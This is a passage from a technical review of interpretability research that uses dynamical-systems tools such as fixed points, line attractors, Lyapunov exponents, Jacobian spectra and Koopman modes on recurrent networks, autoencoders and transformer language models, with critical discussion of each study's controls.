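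$$q(h) = \tfrac12 \lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2.$$

Sussillo and Barak worked with networks in continuous time, where the velocity replaces the difference. The next step is to run the network on its task, pick several hundred of the states it passes through, and adjust each one by gradient descent, keeping the weights fixed, until $q$ stops falling or drops below a chosen cutoff. A state where $q$ reaches zero is a fixed point, and one where $q$ is tiny but not zero is a slow point, which behaves like a fixed point for as long as the task lasts.

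Running the network until it settles finds only the stable fixed points. Many of the informative fixed points are saddles, which attract the state along most directions but repel it along one or a few, so a running network moves away from them.

The last step is to compute the Jacobian at each point and its eigenvalues. A small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has shrunk or grown by a factor of $|\lambda|^k$ after $k$ steps. The time it takes to change by a factor of $e$ is

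$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|},$$

the same formula that gave the depth scale $\xi$ of random networks, with $|\lambda|$ in place of $\chi$. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that the network forgets a displacement in one or two steps. At 0.9 the memory lasts about 10 steps, at 0.99 about 100, and at 0.999 about 1,000.

A single neuron whose state is one number $h$, with the update $F(h) = \tanh(2h)$, shows how this works. Its fixed points, where $F(h) = h$, are zero and roughly 0.96 and −0.96. The slope of $F$ is 2 at zero, so small departures from zero double at each step. At the other two points the slope is 0.17, so small departures shrink about sixfold at each step. The neuron therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value, and an input must push the state past zero to flip that bit.

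### Three small tasks

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to remember three bits and found that it had developed a larger version of this arrangement without being designed to. Each of three inputs was zero except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Starting the search from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and sat at the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and played no obvious role in the task.

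To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took a pulse that flips one bit and varied its strength from 0 to 1. As the strength rose, the state passed closer to a saddle, and then crossed to the new corner.

In a second task, a network of 200 neurons was trained to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, the state traced out a loop with an unstable fixed point in the middle. The eigenvalues at this point included a complex pair, whose imaginary part is a rate of rotation. This rate closely matched the target frequency, even though the state stayed far from the fixed point while the network produced the wave.

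The third task was to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two numbers. A perfect solution would be a plane of fixed points. The trained network had only two exact fixed points, plus a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where drift was negligible during a typical trial of about 30 seconds. A search for exact fixed points alone would have missed the slow points that stored the two numbers. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a set of linear rules, one for each slow point. This linear version stored a new pulse accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but its error was eleven times larger when it had to move the previous pulse into the older slot.

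They had chosen easy tasks on purpose, and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

### A line that holds the verdict on a review

Sentiment classification, deciding whether a review is positive or negative, was a harder test because it uses real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions captured about 90 percent of the variation in the hidden state, far fewer than were needed before training.

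The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve. The curve is an approximate line attractor. Without input, the state moves quickly onto it and then stays almost still. Position along the curve encodes the network's running estimate of the review's sentiment, from negative at one end to positive at the other, because the curve points in the same direction as the readout weights. Words such as "amazing" push the state toward the positive end, words such as "horrible" push it toward the negative end, and neutral words hardly move it.

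The linear approximation makes this precise. It uses two Jacobians, $J_{\text{rec}}$ for changes in the state and $J_{\text{inp}}$ for changes in the input. If a word $x$ comes $k$ steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is

$$J_{\text{rec}}^{\,k}\, J_{\text{inp}}\, x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a^{\top} J_{\text{inp}}\, x\big).$$

The term $J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ is the immediate change the word makes to the state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of that change enters pattern $a$, the factor $\lambda_a^k$ determines how much of it remains at the end, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction of the resulting change in the state. For the slowest pattern, the bracketed values had opposite signs for positive and negative words and were near zero for neutral words, and $r_a$ pointed along the curve of fixed points.

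The slowest pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so at the end of one, the slowest pattern still retains about 84 percent of the first word's effect, while the next two each retain about 17 percent.

The network mostly adds up positive and negative words. The linear rules work well for a single step, with an error of about 10 percent in the predicted state, but the errors accumulate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linearised LSTM over whole reviews, it classified them much worse than the original. A bag-of-words model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights regardless of order, provides a better estimate of how much the mechanism contributes to accuracy. It reached 93.4 percent on Yelp, against 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU, and on IMDB film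 reviews it beat all four recurrent networks. The line attractor thus explains most of the networks' accuracy, but a much simpler model achieves that part too, so the networks' advantage of about two points on Yelp still needed explaining.

### How "not" changes the next word

The GRU's accuracy depends partly on word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each review, and the GRU lost about 4 points of accuracy, which brought it close to the bag-of-words model. This was probably because shuffling breaks up phrases like "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another.

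To see how a network handles these, they first trained one on an invented language in which one word doubles the value of the next word and another reverses the values of the next four. Both words pushed the state off the line, and it stayed off for as long as the effect lasted. The input Jacobian is different away from the line, so the same word pushes the state by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

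Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this to find such words in the GRU trained on Yelp, measuring how much the input Jacobian changed after the network processed each of the 10,000 most common words. The largest changes came from words like "not", "never" and "very", along with less expected ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions captured 96 percent of the sideways movement. The effect faded with an average time constant of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Neither was among the two directions in which the state varied most, so a plot of the main directions of activity would not have shown the mechanism.

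They then tested it by removing the sideways component from the state at every step. The network stopped responding to modifier words but went on adding up the ordinary ones. The network's starting state for each review also lies off the line, in a position that exaggerates the effect of the first few words. Removing the sideways part of that starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews, whereas removing two random directions did not lower it.

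Finally, they added the same effects to the bag-of-words model one at a time:

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| with modifier words whose effect fades | 94.76% |
| with separate weights for words that follow a modifier | 95.40% |
| with extra emphasis at the start and end of the review | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The full version recovers about 90 percent of the GRU's advantage. The IMDB result is harder to interpret. The extended model scored 90.75 percent, above the GRU's 89.63, but closed only about 60 percent of the gap between the bag of words and the LSTM, the best network. Matching accuracy cannot prove that two models work in the same way. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the GRU itself depends on the directions the analysis identified. Together, the two studies show what the network stores, how each word changes it,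 and what stops working when part of it is removed.

### What different networks have in common

An explanation of one network is more useful if it carries over to others. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine wave, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization, with 30 random initializations of each combination.

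They compared the geometry of the networks' hidden states by measuring how well a linear transformation can align the states of two networks that receive the same inputs. They also compared the arrangement of the fixed points. For the three-bit memory, they drew this arrangement as a graph in which each node is a fixed point and each arrow gives the probability that a state starting near one fixed point ends up at another.

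Geometry differed systematically with architecture and activation function. In some cases, an untrained network resembled a trained one more than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other, even though both solved the task. A comparison of geometry can therefore reflect the choice of activation function more than what the networks learned.

The fixed points varied much less. Nearly all the memory networks had the same graph. Every sine-wave network had one fixed point per frequency with a slightly unstable rotation around it, and all the adding networks formed an approximate line attractor. Some details still depended on the design, as vanilla networks added using a single eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks used many. The method only works on networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out those with an unusual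 number, which were fewer than one in ten.

The task seems to determine the arrangement in other cases too. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) builds on this, describing how networks that sort text into $N$ categories keep their evidence on an attractor with $N-1$ dimensions. The attractor is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. This regularity makes a new network easier to understand, but it limits what the arrangement can reveal about an individual one, because two classifiers with the same line attractor may still give the same word different weights.

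### The whole Lyapunov spectrum

Fixed-point analysis holds the input constant, but a running network receives a new input at every step. Lyapunov exponents don't require a constant input, because they describe how small perturbations evolve along the path that the network's state takes. Theorists use the full list of exponents, called the Lyapunov spectrum, to study random networks, as in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020). *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, 2020) proposed using the spectrum to check whether training is going well, and Vogt developed the idea in a dissertation, *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology* (2023).

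Computing the Lyapunov spectrum means tracking several perturbations together. The calculation starts with perpendicular vectors of length one and multiplies them by the Jacobian at each step. Because repeated multiplication would turn them all toward the fastest-growing direction, the calculation makes them perpendicular again after each step and records how much each one stretched. The average logarithm of each vector's stretches gives one exponent. Vogt used 100 steps on each of 10 input sequences.

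At a fixed point, the Lyapunov exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues' absolute values, so an eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to an exponent of about −0.01. A line attractor has one exponent close to zero and the rest clearly negative. According to *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022), a spectrum with only negative exponents indicates convergence to a fixed point, and the mean exponent gives the rate at which volumes shrink.

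Vogt first trained 60 LSTMs with different learning rates and dropout rates to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero tended to have a lower loss on held-out text, which fits the idea that prediction needs memory. In a second task, 30 LSTMs predicted the movements of a human body from motion-capture sensors, and the mean exponent correlated with the loss. In a third, networks with an antisymmetric design classified handwritten digits, and the better ones tended to have a smaller largest exponent, the reverse of the pattern for text.

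Vogt describes these correlations as moderate. The useful statistic changes with the task, so choosing it in advance requires knowing the task well. Vogt therefore trained another network to predict the loss from the entire spectrum. This predictor separated good networks from bad ones better than any single statistic, across different sizes, architectures and initial weights. A simpler predictor, given spectra from 40 percent of the way through training, captured how the final loss would depend on network size and initial weights, but its predictions differed noticeably for very similar networks.

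For the 315 networks trained to read digits, a small predictor did better with Lyapunov spectra than with the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. However, the spectra had an advantage in this comparison because they were averaged over 500 steps, while the eigenvalues came from a random state and input. The more important comparison is with the loss early in training, which anyone training a network already has. On the *War and Peace* task, the largest exponent kept rising after the loss had stopped improving, so it would have been of little use as an early signal there. The mean exponent settled sooner.

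The spectrum also discards the directions that made the sentiment analysis informative. An exponent near zero implies that a network can remember something for a long time, but it would be the same whether the network stored sentiment or review length. Vogt's later work recovers some of this information by keeping the directions and the stretch at each step. The network's predictions were most sensitive to input changes when the stretch was largest, and the most expanding directions increasingly lined up with the main directions of the training gradient.

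### Attractors in autoencoders

Some networks that are not recurrent can still act as a repeated map. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a code, and a decoder $D$, which reconstructs the image from the code. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, decode a code and encode the result again:

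$$z_{t+1} = E(D(z_t)).$$

Each round starts and ends with a code, so the rounds can repeat indefinitely without further training. Fumero and colleagues argue that the map usually contracts near the training data. Penalties on large weights favour contraction, and so does training on corrupted images, which teaches the network to undo small changes. In practice the codes often settle at attractors.

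The appearance of the attractors depends on how tightly the network compresses its input. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. With the shortest codes, the decoded attractors closely resembled individual training images, and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. With longer codes, the resemblance faded and reconstruction of new images improved. A similar shift happened during training. The number of attractors grew from one to many, then levelled off together with the test error.

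They also tried to read out what a large network had stored without giving it any data. Starting from 4,096 random codes, they found attractors of the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. Combinations of a few of these attractors reconstructed photographs, satellite images and medical images better than combinations of random perpendicular codes did. This is a weak baseline, since random codes contain nothing that the network has learned. The decoded attractors look like textures and geometric patterns, without recognisable objects.

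The test most relevant to monitoring used unfamiliar images. The model was a transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection. Fumero and colleagues computed the attractors of 2,000 training images. They then iterated each test image and averaged the distance between the points on its path and the nearest of these attractors. A large average marked the image as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for this score and three alternatives on four other image collections:

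| Score | SUN397 | Places365 | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to attractors | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's code lies from the average training code, adjusted for how much the codes vary in each direction. The attractor score did best on all four image collections, by a wide margin on the two collections of scenes but by only 0.03 or 0.04 over Mahalanobis distance on the other two. The nearest-neighbour score fell below chance on both scene collections, but it was averaged over 2,000 neighbours, which is a lot for a method based on close matches, and a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar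 images, the attractor score still accepted 26 to 30 percent of unfamiliar ones.

### Why the map has to repeat

All these analyses assume that the network applies the same function at every step. An ordinary transformer applies a different function at each layer, because each layer has its own weights. Suppose one layer computes $x/2 + 1$ and the next computes $x/2 - 1$. The first leaves the value 2 unchanged, but the second turns it into 0, so a fixed point of one layer is little help in predicting where the signal ends up.

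Eigenvalues stop being informative for the same reason. The factor $|\lambda|^k$ comes from multiplying by one matrix $k$ times. The matrix $A$ from the earlier example has two eigenvalues of 0.5, and so does its transpose, but applying $A$ and then its transpose stretches one direction about a hundredfold. A stack of layers could therefore amplify a signal enormously even if every layer had small eigenvalues. Researchers can look for attractor-like behaviour in the residual stream, but they have to measure it across the whole stack.

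One way around this is to treat the entire stack of layers as a single map and feed its output back in as input. Fumero and colleagues tried this with two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B. For each of 1,000 texts, they passed the last layer's vectors back into the first layer 300 times. The changes between passes became smaller and the vectors stayed bounded, which suggests contraction. But neither model receives its own final vectors as input in normal use, so any attractors belong to a system that the experimenters created. Fumero and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and did not analyse what the attractors might contain.

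Looped transformers, also known as recurrent-depth models, are a more natural case because they pass the residual stream through one block of layers many times before producing an answer. With the input text held fixed, the block is a single map, so the method of Sussillo and Barak applies directly. The state may settle at a fixed point or cycle through several states in an orbit. Minimising $q$ for one pass would miss an orbit, because every state on it moves. But each state on a three-pass orbit returns to itself after three passes, which makes it a fixed point of the three passes combined. A search for orbits can therefore minimise the movement over several passes instead.

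The recursive Sudoku solvers that Krishna and colleagues studied are small models of this kind. In such models, how far the state moved on the latest pass takes little compute to measure and indicates whether further passes would change the answer. It doesn't show whether the answer is right, since a wrong answer can also be a fixed point.

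## Lyapunov exponents and Jacobians across the layers of trained networks

Even when a trained network does not apply the same map repeatedly, researchers can measure how a small change to the input or the residual stream grows or shrinks through the layers. They first did this in small classifiers and now do it in language models with 8 billion parameters.

### Ridges along class boundaries

In 2023, Storm and colleagues mapped the largest finite-time exponent across the inputs of trained classifiers. They generated 40,000 points in a plane and trained fully connected tanh networks to tell those inside a circle from those outside it. Every network classified at least 98 percent of points correctly. In narrow, deep networks the exponent was large along the circle, the boundary between the classes, and small elsewhere. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the boundary.

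A classifier needs such a ridge because two points on opposite sides of the boundary must get clearly different outputs, however close together they are. If the nearest opposing points are 0.01 apart and their outputs must differ by 1, the network has to stretch that gap a hundredfold. The exponent is the natural logarithm of the stretch divided by the number of layers, so it would be 0.58 with 8 layers and 0.29 with 16. Storm and colleagues found that the total stretch on the ridge levels off as networks get deeper, at a value that depends on how densely the training points are packed.

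The ridges faded as the networks became wider. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the last layer can separate the classes by itself. Storm and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the hidden layers random and training only the output weights. The error fell as width increased, although fully trained networks still did better. A network without ridges can therefore still have a class boundary. Current language models have thousands of dimensions per token, so the ridges found in narrow classifiers may not appear in them.

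Storm and colleagues also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The exponent was small or negative for typical digits and larger near the boundaries between them. Inputs with larger exponents had higher error rates, and ten networks trained from different starting weights gave less certain predictions for them. When the researchers gradually altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose on the way to the boundary and fell beyond it. These results link the exponent to the boundaries the network has learned. But Storm and colleagues did not test whether the exponent flags errors better than the network's own output probabilities, which take much less computation to obtain.

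*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* finds the same ridges in continuous-depth networks, also on two-dimensional tasks. Penalizing large exponents during training lowered the ridge at the class boundary, so its height depends on the training method as well as the task.

### Exponents over the training of Pythia

Farid measured Lyapunov exponents in two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. Pythia's developers published the weights from many points in training, including the random starting weights, which serve as an untrained control. At several of these points, Farid computed the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian and of the whole stack's Jacobian. A further measure is the logarithm of the stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' largest singular values. This ratio equals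 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most.

| Quantity | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the larger model, a typical layer's strongest stretch rose from a factor of 1.8 to nearly 9, measured relative to the length of the residual stream. The exponent of the whole stack rose much less, because the layers increasingly stretched different directions.

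The two kinds of exponent also changed over different periods of training. In Pythia-70M, the exponent of the whole stack had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the single-layer exponents were still rising when training ended. When the model's dynamics appear to stop changing therefore depends on which exponent is tracked.

The first two rows of the table are not directly comparable, because Farid corrects only the single-layer exponents for the growth in the stream's length. The missing correction can be calculated from the alignment ratio, which uses uncorrected values. For the trained 160M model, dividing 0.58 by 0.22 gives an uncorrected layer average of about 2.64. This is 0.47 higher than the corrected average of 2.17, and the difference is the growth in the stream's length per layer. Subtracting it from 0.58 leaves a corrected exponent of about 0.1 for the whole stack. The same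 calculation gives roughly 0.35 for the trained 70M model. Before training, the corrected values were about 0.2 and 0.3. Relative to the length of the stream, even the most sensitive perturbation grows at most about tenfold from the first layer to the last, and training hardly changes this.

The correction also has a weakness. Farid notes that a few activations in trained language models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and almost independent of the input. These few entries may therefore determine most of the measured length. The sample was also small, at eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and Farid leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

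### Which parts of a layer stretch

Jaca and colleagues mainly study how generated texts diverge, but they also measured the parts of a layer (attention, normalization and the feed-forward network that acts on each token) separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got qualitatively the same results.

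The feed-forward network's largest singular value was above 1 in every layer, and its mean squared singular value, the counterpart of $\chi$ in random networks, was above 1 in all but the first few. Both increased toward the end of the model. Jaca and colleagues also derived a formula for the mean squared value that ignores correlations between weights, as mean-field theory does. The formula matched the measurements well except in the second and third layers, so this part of the theory seems to hold after training better than its assumptions would suggest.

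Attention also expanded perturbations in every layer. Jaca and colleagues measured attention's Jacobian for all $N$ tokens of the text together, and its largest singular value grew roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. They attribute the expansion to the way a perturbation changes the attention weights, but copying alone could produce the same scaling. If all $N$ tokens take their input from the first one, a perturbation of length 1 in that token is copied to all $N$. The combined length is $\sqrt{N}$, even though the perturbation has not grown in any single token. Exponents measured over whole texts are therefore comparable only for texts of the same length.

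Normalization has the opposite effect. It divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size $S$, and its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{S}\,P,$$

where $P$ removes the part of a perturbation that points along the vector itself. A perturbation shrinks at least tenfold if $S$ is 10, but it can double if $S$ is 0.5. Jaca and colleagues compare the alternation of expanding and contracting parts to the stretching and folding that produce chaos.

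The comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the token embeddings and the output weights of every attention and feed-forward block by 10 makes the residual stream ten times larger. Normalization cancels this change before each block and before the final prediction, so the model computes the same function. But the measured expansion of the blocks becomes ten times larger and the contraction by normalization ten times stronger, so only their combined effect describes the model.

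Jaca and colleagues measured that combined effect by slightly displacing one token's vector and following the displacement through the layers. The displacement grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about constant through the middle and shrank in the last ones, even though the feed-forward blocks stretch most there. Doubling the initial displacement doubled the later one, down to the limit of numerical precision. This supports using Jacobians, which describe infinitesimal changes, for small changes of realistic size. As in the Pythia results, individual parts stretched strongly but the model as a whole did not.

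### The spectra of whole layers

A single Lyapunov exponent omits most of the information in a Jacobian. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they used the untrained starting weights as a control.

About 98 percent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which means that layers rotate perturbations as well as stretching them. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. However, the high share of complex eigenvalues is no evidence of a learned mechanism, because nearly 99 percent of the eigenvalues of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers are also complex, with only about 51 real ones on average.

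Another measure compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the output directions they turn into. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama it rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. Early layers therefore move the perturbations they stretch most into new directions, while late layers mostly leave their direction unchanged. The residual connection explains much of the difference, because its identity matrix makes up a growing share of the Jacobian in later layers. With the identity removed, the measure stayed below about 0.20 everywhere. Training also lowered the average in the middle layers of OLMo, from 0.95 to 0.65.

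Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the Jacobian of the whole stack of layers by its effective rank, which estimates how many directions account for most of the squared stretch. A matrix that stretches ten directions equally and erases the rest has an effective rank of 10. The effective rank over the full depth of Llama was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions, and for Gemma it was 5.9. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so the architecture alone cannot explain the narrowing.

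To find the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which rotates the coordinates so that a matrix has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and only zeros below it. The entries above the diagonal are the non-normal part. The matrix $A$ from the earlier example already has this form, and its non-normal part is the 10 in the upper right corner. Setting the 10 to zero leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5 but removes all the temporary growth. When they removed the non-normal part from every layer's Jacobian, the effective rank of Llama's stack rose from 7.1 to 45. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216. The narrowing therefore depends on the particular non-normal structure that training produces, and it would not be visible from the eigenvalues alone.

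The definition of effective rank does not imply an upper limit on how many independent features can pass from the input to the output, although Fernando and Guitchounts interpret it as one. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves 99 others unchanged has an effective rank of about 20, but all 100 directions pass through it. Different texts may also use different directions, in which case the model as a whole would use many more than seven.

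The Jacobians also leave out the movement of information between tokens, which is an essential part of a transformer. To keep the calculation manageable, Fernando and Guitchounts passed one token's vector at a time through each layer, without the rest of the text. Softmax over a single score always gives 1, so the attention weights could not change. Fernando and Guitchounts also averaged each layer's Jacobians over the 1,000 texts before computing eigenvalues or removing the non-normal part, and the averaging may cancel effects that vary from text to text. The results describe how layers transform isolated tokens and may not hold for tokens in context.

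Researchers also disagree about whether neighbouring layers align, and the answer depends on the model and on how they define the Jacobian. Farid found that the alignment ratio fell during training. In Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts found no more overlap than chance between the directions one layer stretches most and those the next layer responds to most. In OLMo, the overlap was at chance before training and twice chance afterward, though still tiny. They also cite work by Aubry and colleagues, which left the residual connection out of the Jacobian and found, in more than 30 models, that stronger alignment between layers went with better benchmark scores. When Fernando and Guitchounts also left out the residual connection, the overlap rose to nearly four times chance in OLMo but barely changed in Llama.

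### Do displaced states return?

If the residual stream had an attractor, a displaced state would move back toward its usual path. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the two directions along which the stream varies most across layers and texts. They then ran one nine-word prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaced the stream's vector with a point from a grid in the plane of those two directions. They plotted arrows showing where each displaced state moved over the next 12 half-layers, where a half-layer is either the attention or the feed-forward block.

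States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back toward the original path more reliably than those displaced at the very beginning or near the end. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as self-correction, "akin to a pseudo-attractor". In the abstract and discussion they locate the effect in the lower layers, although their results point to the middle ones.

The displacement was also large, because the experiment specified only two coordinates and set the other 4,094 to their average values, which removed most of the information about the text. In addition, a state can return to its usual place in a two-dimensional plot and still be far from it in the other dimensions. In a different model, the displacements that Jaca and colleagues followed stayed the same size through the middle layers instead of shrinking. Both results could hold if layers correct large displacements in the main plane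 but let small ones in other directions persist. No experiment has yet compared the two cases in the same model.

The 2025 study ran no such test on an untrained model, so its results can't establish that training produced the return. In a separate analysis from the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate of the stream against its rate of change. The path turned about 11 times over the 64 half-layers, compared with almost zero when they shuffled the layer order as a control. They liken these turns to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that rises and falls tends to circle in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A random walk with steps of similar size would be a stricter control than shuffling.

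Farid's measurements on GPT-2 show how much an untrained control can change the interpretation of a result. Simplified mathematical models of attention predict that token vectors cluster with depth, as in rank collapse, which would make the cluster a kind of attractor. Farid measured the length of the average of the tokens' unit vectors, which is 1 when they all point the same way. With random weights, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over 12 layers, as the theory predicts. In trained GPT-2, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The trained tokens were already similar at the first layer and didn't draw closer together, so their alignment at the last layer is not evidence of attraction.

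"Attractor" is too strong a word for any of these results, because a transformer stops after a few dozen layers, so researchers can't show that a state stays where it arrived. A more modest claim would be that displaced states move closer together between two specified layers. Researchers could test this by applying random displacements of several sizes across many prompts and comparing the results with those from an untrained copy of the model.

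### Topic fingerprints from a linear fit

Koopman analysis takes a different approach. Instead of computing derivatives at one state, researchers record many pairs of successive states and fit a single matrix $A$ that predicts the second from the first:

$$h_{\ell+1} \approx A\,h_{\ell}.$$

The eigenvectors of $A$, called modes, are directions that the fitted motion rotates or rescales in a simple way. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fits a separate $A$ for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using 100 questions per subject and all layers at once. The 50 modes that contribute most to the motion form the subject's fingerprint. Two fingerprints are close if their modes span similar subspaces.

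In Qwen2.5-3B, 72 percent of subjects had their nearest fingerprint in the same broad category, such as the humanities, against 24 percent by chance. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions in half and made a fingerprint from each half, they could match the halves 97 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. Most of the information about topics appeared only with about ten modes. Results were similar in seven models from two families, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Computer science, econometrics and computer security had machine learning among their closest neighbours, which Kayal and Dashti tentatively attribute to shared quantitative reasoning.

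They also report that a linear map explains about 99 percent of the variation between successive layers in the model's interior. Much of this is persistence, because each layer adds only a modest update to the stream. On five subjects, predicting that the next state equals the current one gave an average error of 24.5 percent, and the fitted matrix reduced it to 19.0 percent. The linear map captures part of what the layers do, but a good fit to typical paths is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a perturbation in a direction that those paths rarely take.

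The fingerprints are reproducible and contain information about the topic. However, chemistry questions and law questions use different words, so the average activation for each subject might separate them equally well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test this, or change the model along the identified directions to see whether its answers depend on them. The results so far show that activations differ by topic, which a probe could also detect, but not whether the dynamics add anything.

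### Do trained networks sit near criticality?

Some researchers argue that good networks both start and finish training near the edge of chaos. Storm and colleagues trained networks with 8 hidden layers from three starting points, whose average exponents were below, at and above zero. In all three cases, training moved the distribution of exponents toward zero. They attribute this to the ridges, since a classifier needs positive exponents at its boundaries and negative ones elsewhere.

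Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, followed a network with one hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons as it learned to classify images of clothing. They defined order and chaos by what would happen if the layer's output were fed back into it indefinitely. The network started in the ordered phase, and its weights grew during training. Its loss on new images was lowest near the boundary between the phases, and further training carried it into the chaotic phase. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, could hold the network at the boundary, and the strength that did so also gave the highest test accuracy.

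The match is suggestive, but the network never feeds the layer's output back in when it classifies an image. Weights usually grow during training, and the loss on new data often falls and then rises as a network overfits, so the minimum could coincide with the boundary by chance, and a single task can't rule that out. The experiment also contradicts the idea that ordinary training settles at criticality, because without the right amount of weight decay the network moved past it.

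*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) studies models that apply self-attention repeatedly and so are closer to transformers. The accurate models had Lyapunov exponents near zero, and the largest was about 0.1, which is slightly chaotic. Normalization concentrated the exponents around zero. The pattern appeared in image classification and language modelling.

The measurements below differ on how close ordinary transformers are to criticality, but none shows training moving a language model toward it. In trained Pythia models, the largest Lyapunov exponent of each layer is far from its critical value, and training moves it further away. The whole stack is clearly expansive without a correction for the growth of the residual stream, but its exponent is close to zero with the correction. In OLMo, most eigenvalues of the untrained layers' Jacobians lie close to 1 because the residual connection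 dominates, and training spreads them out.

An exponent near zero can also reflect a network's depth. If a network stretches its most sensitive direction a hundredfold in total, the exponent is 0.77 with 6 layers, 0.14 with 32 and 0.05 with 96. The 96-layer network would appear almost critical, although all three are equally sensitive. Normalization also limits the growth of the signal, so a small exponent may reflect the architecture rather than what the model has learned. A convincing test would compare the total stretch of trained and untrained copies of the same model, with the same correction for the length of the stream. For two small models, the approximate Pythia figures show about the same corrected stretch before and after training.

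## Loops, chaos and attractors in generated text

A single pass through a transformer's layers takes only a few dozen steps, but the model can generate thousands of tokens, enough for the text to settle into a pattern or drift far from where it began. Users also notice unusual behaviour first in the generated text.

### One flipped token

Jaca and colleagues tested how strongly a generated text depends on its exact starting point. They used the small DeepSeek reasoning model whose layers they also measured, with greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token. They perturbed the prompt's vectors by a distance of 0.00025 to 0.0005 and compared the runs by the distance between their last-layer vectors, smoothed over windows of 16 tokens.

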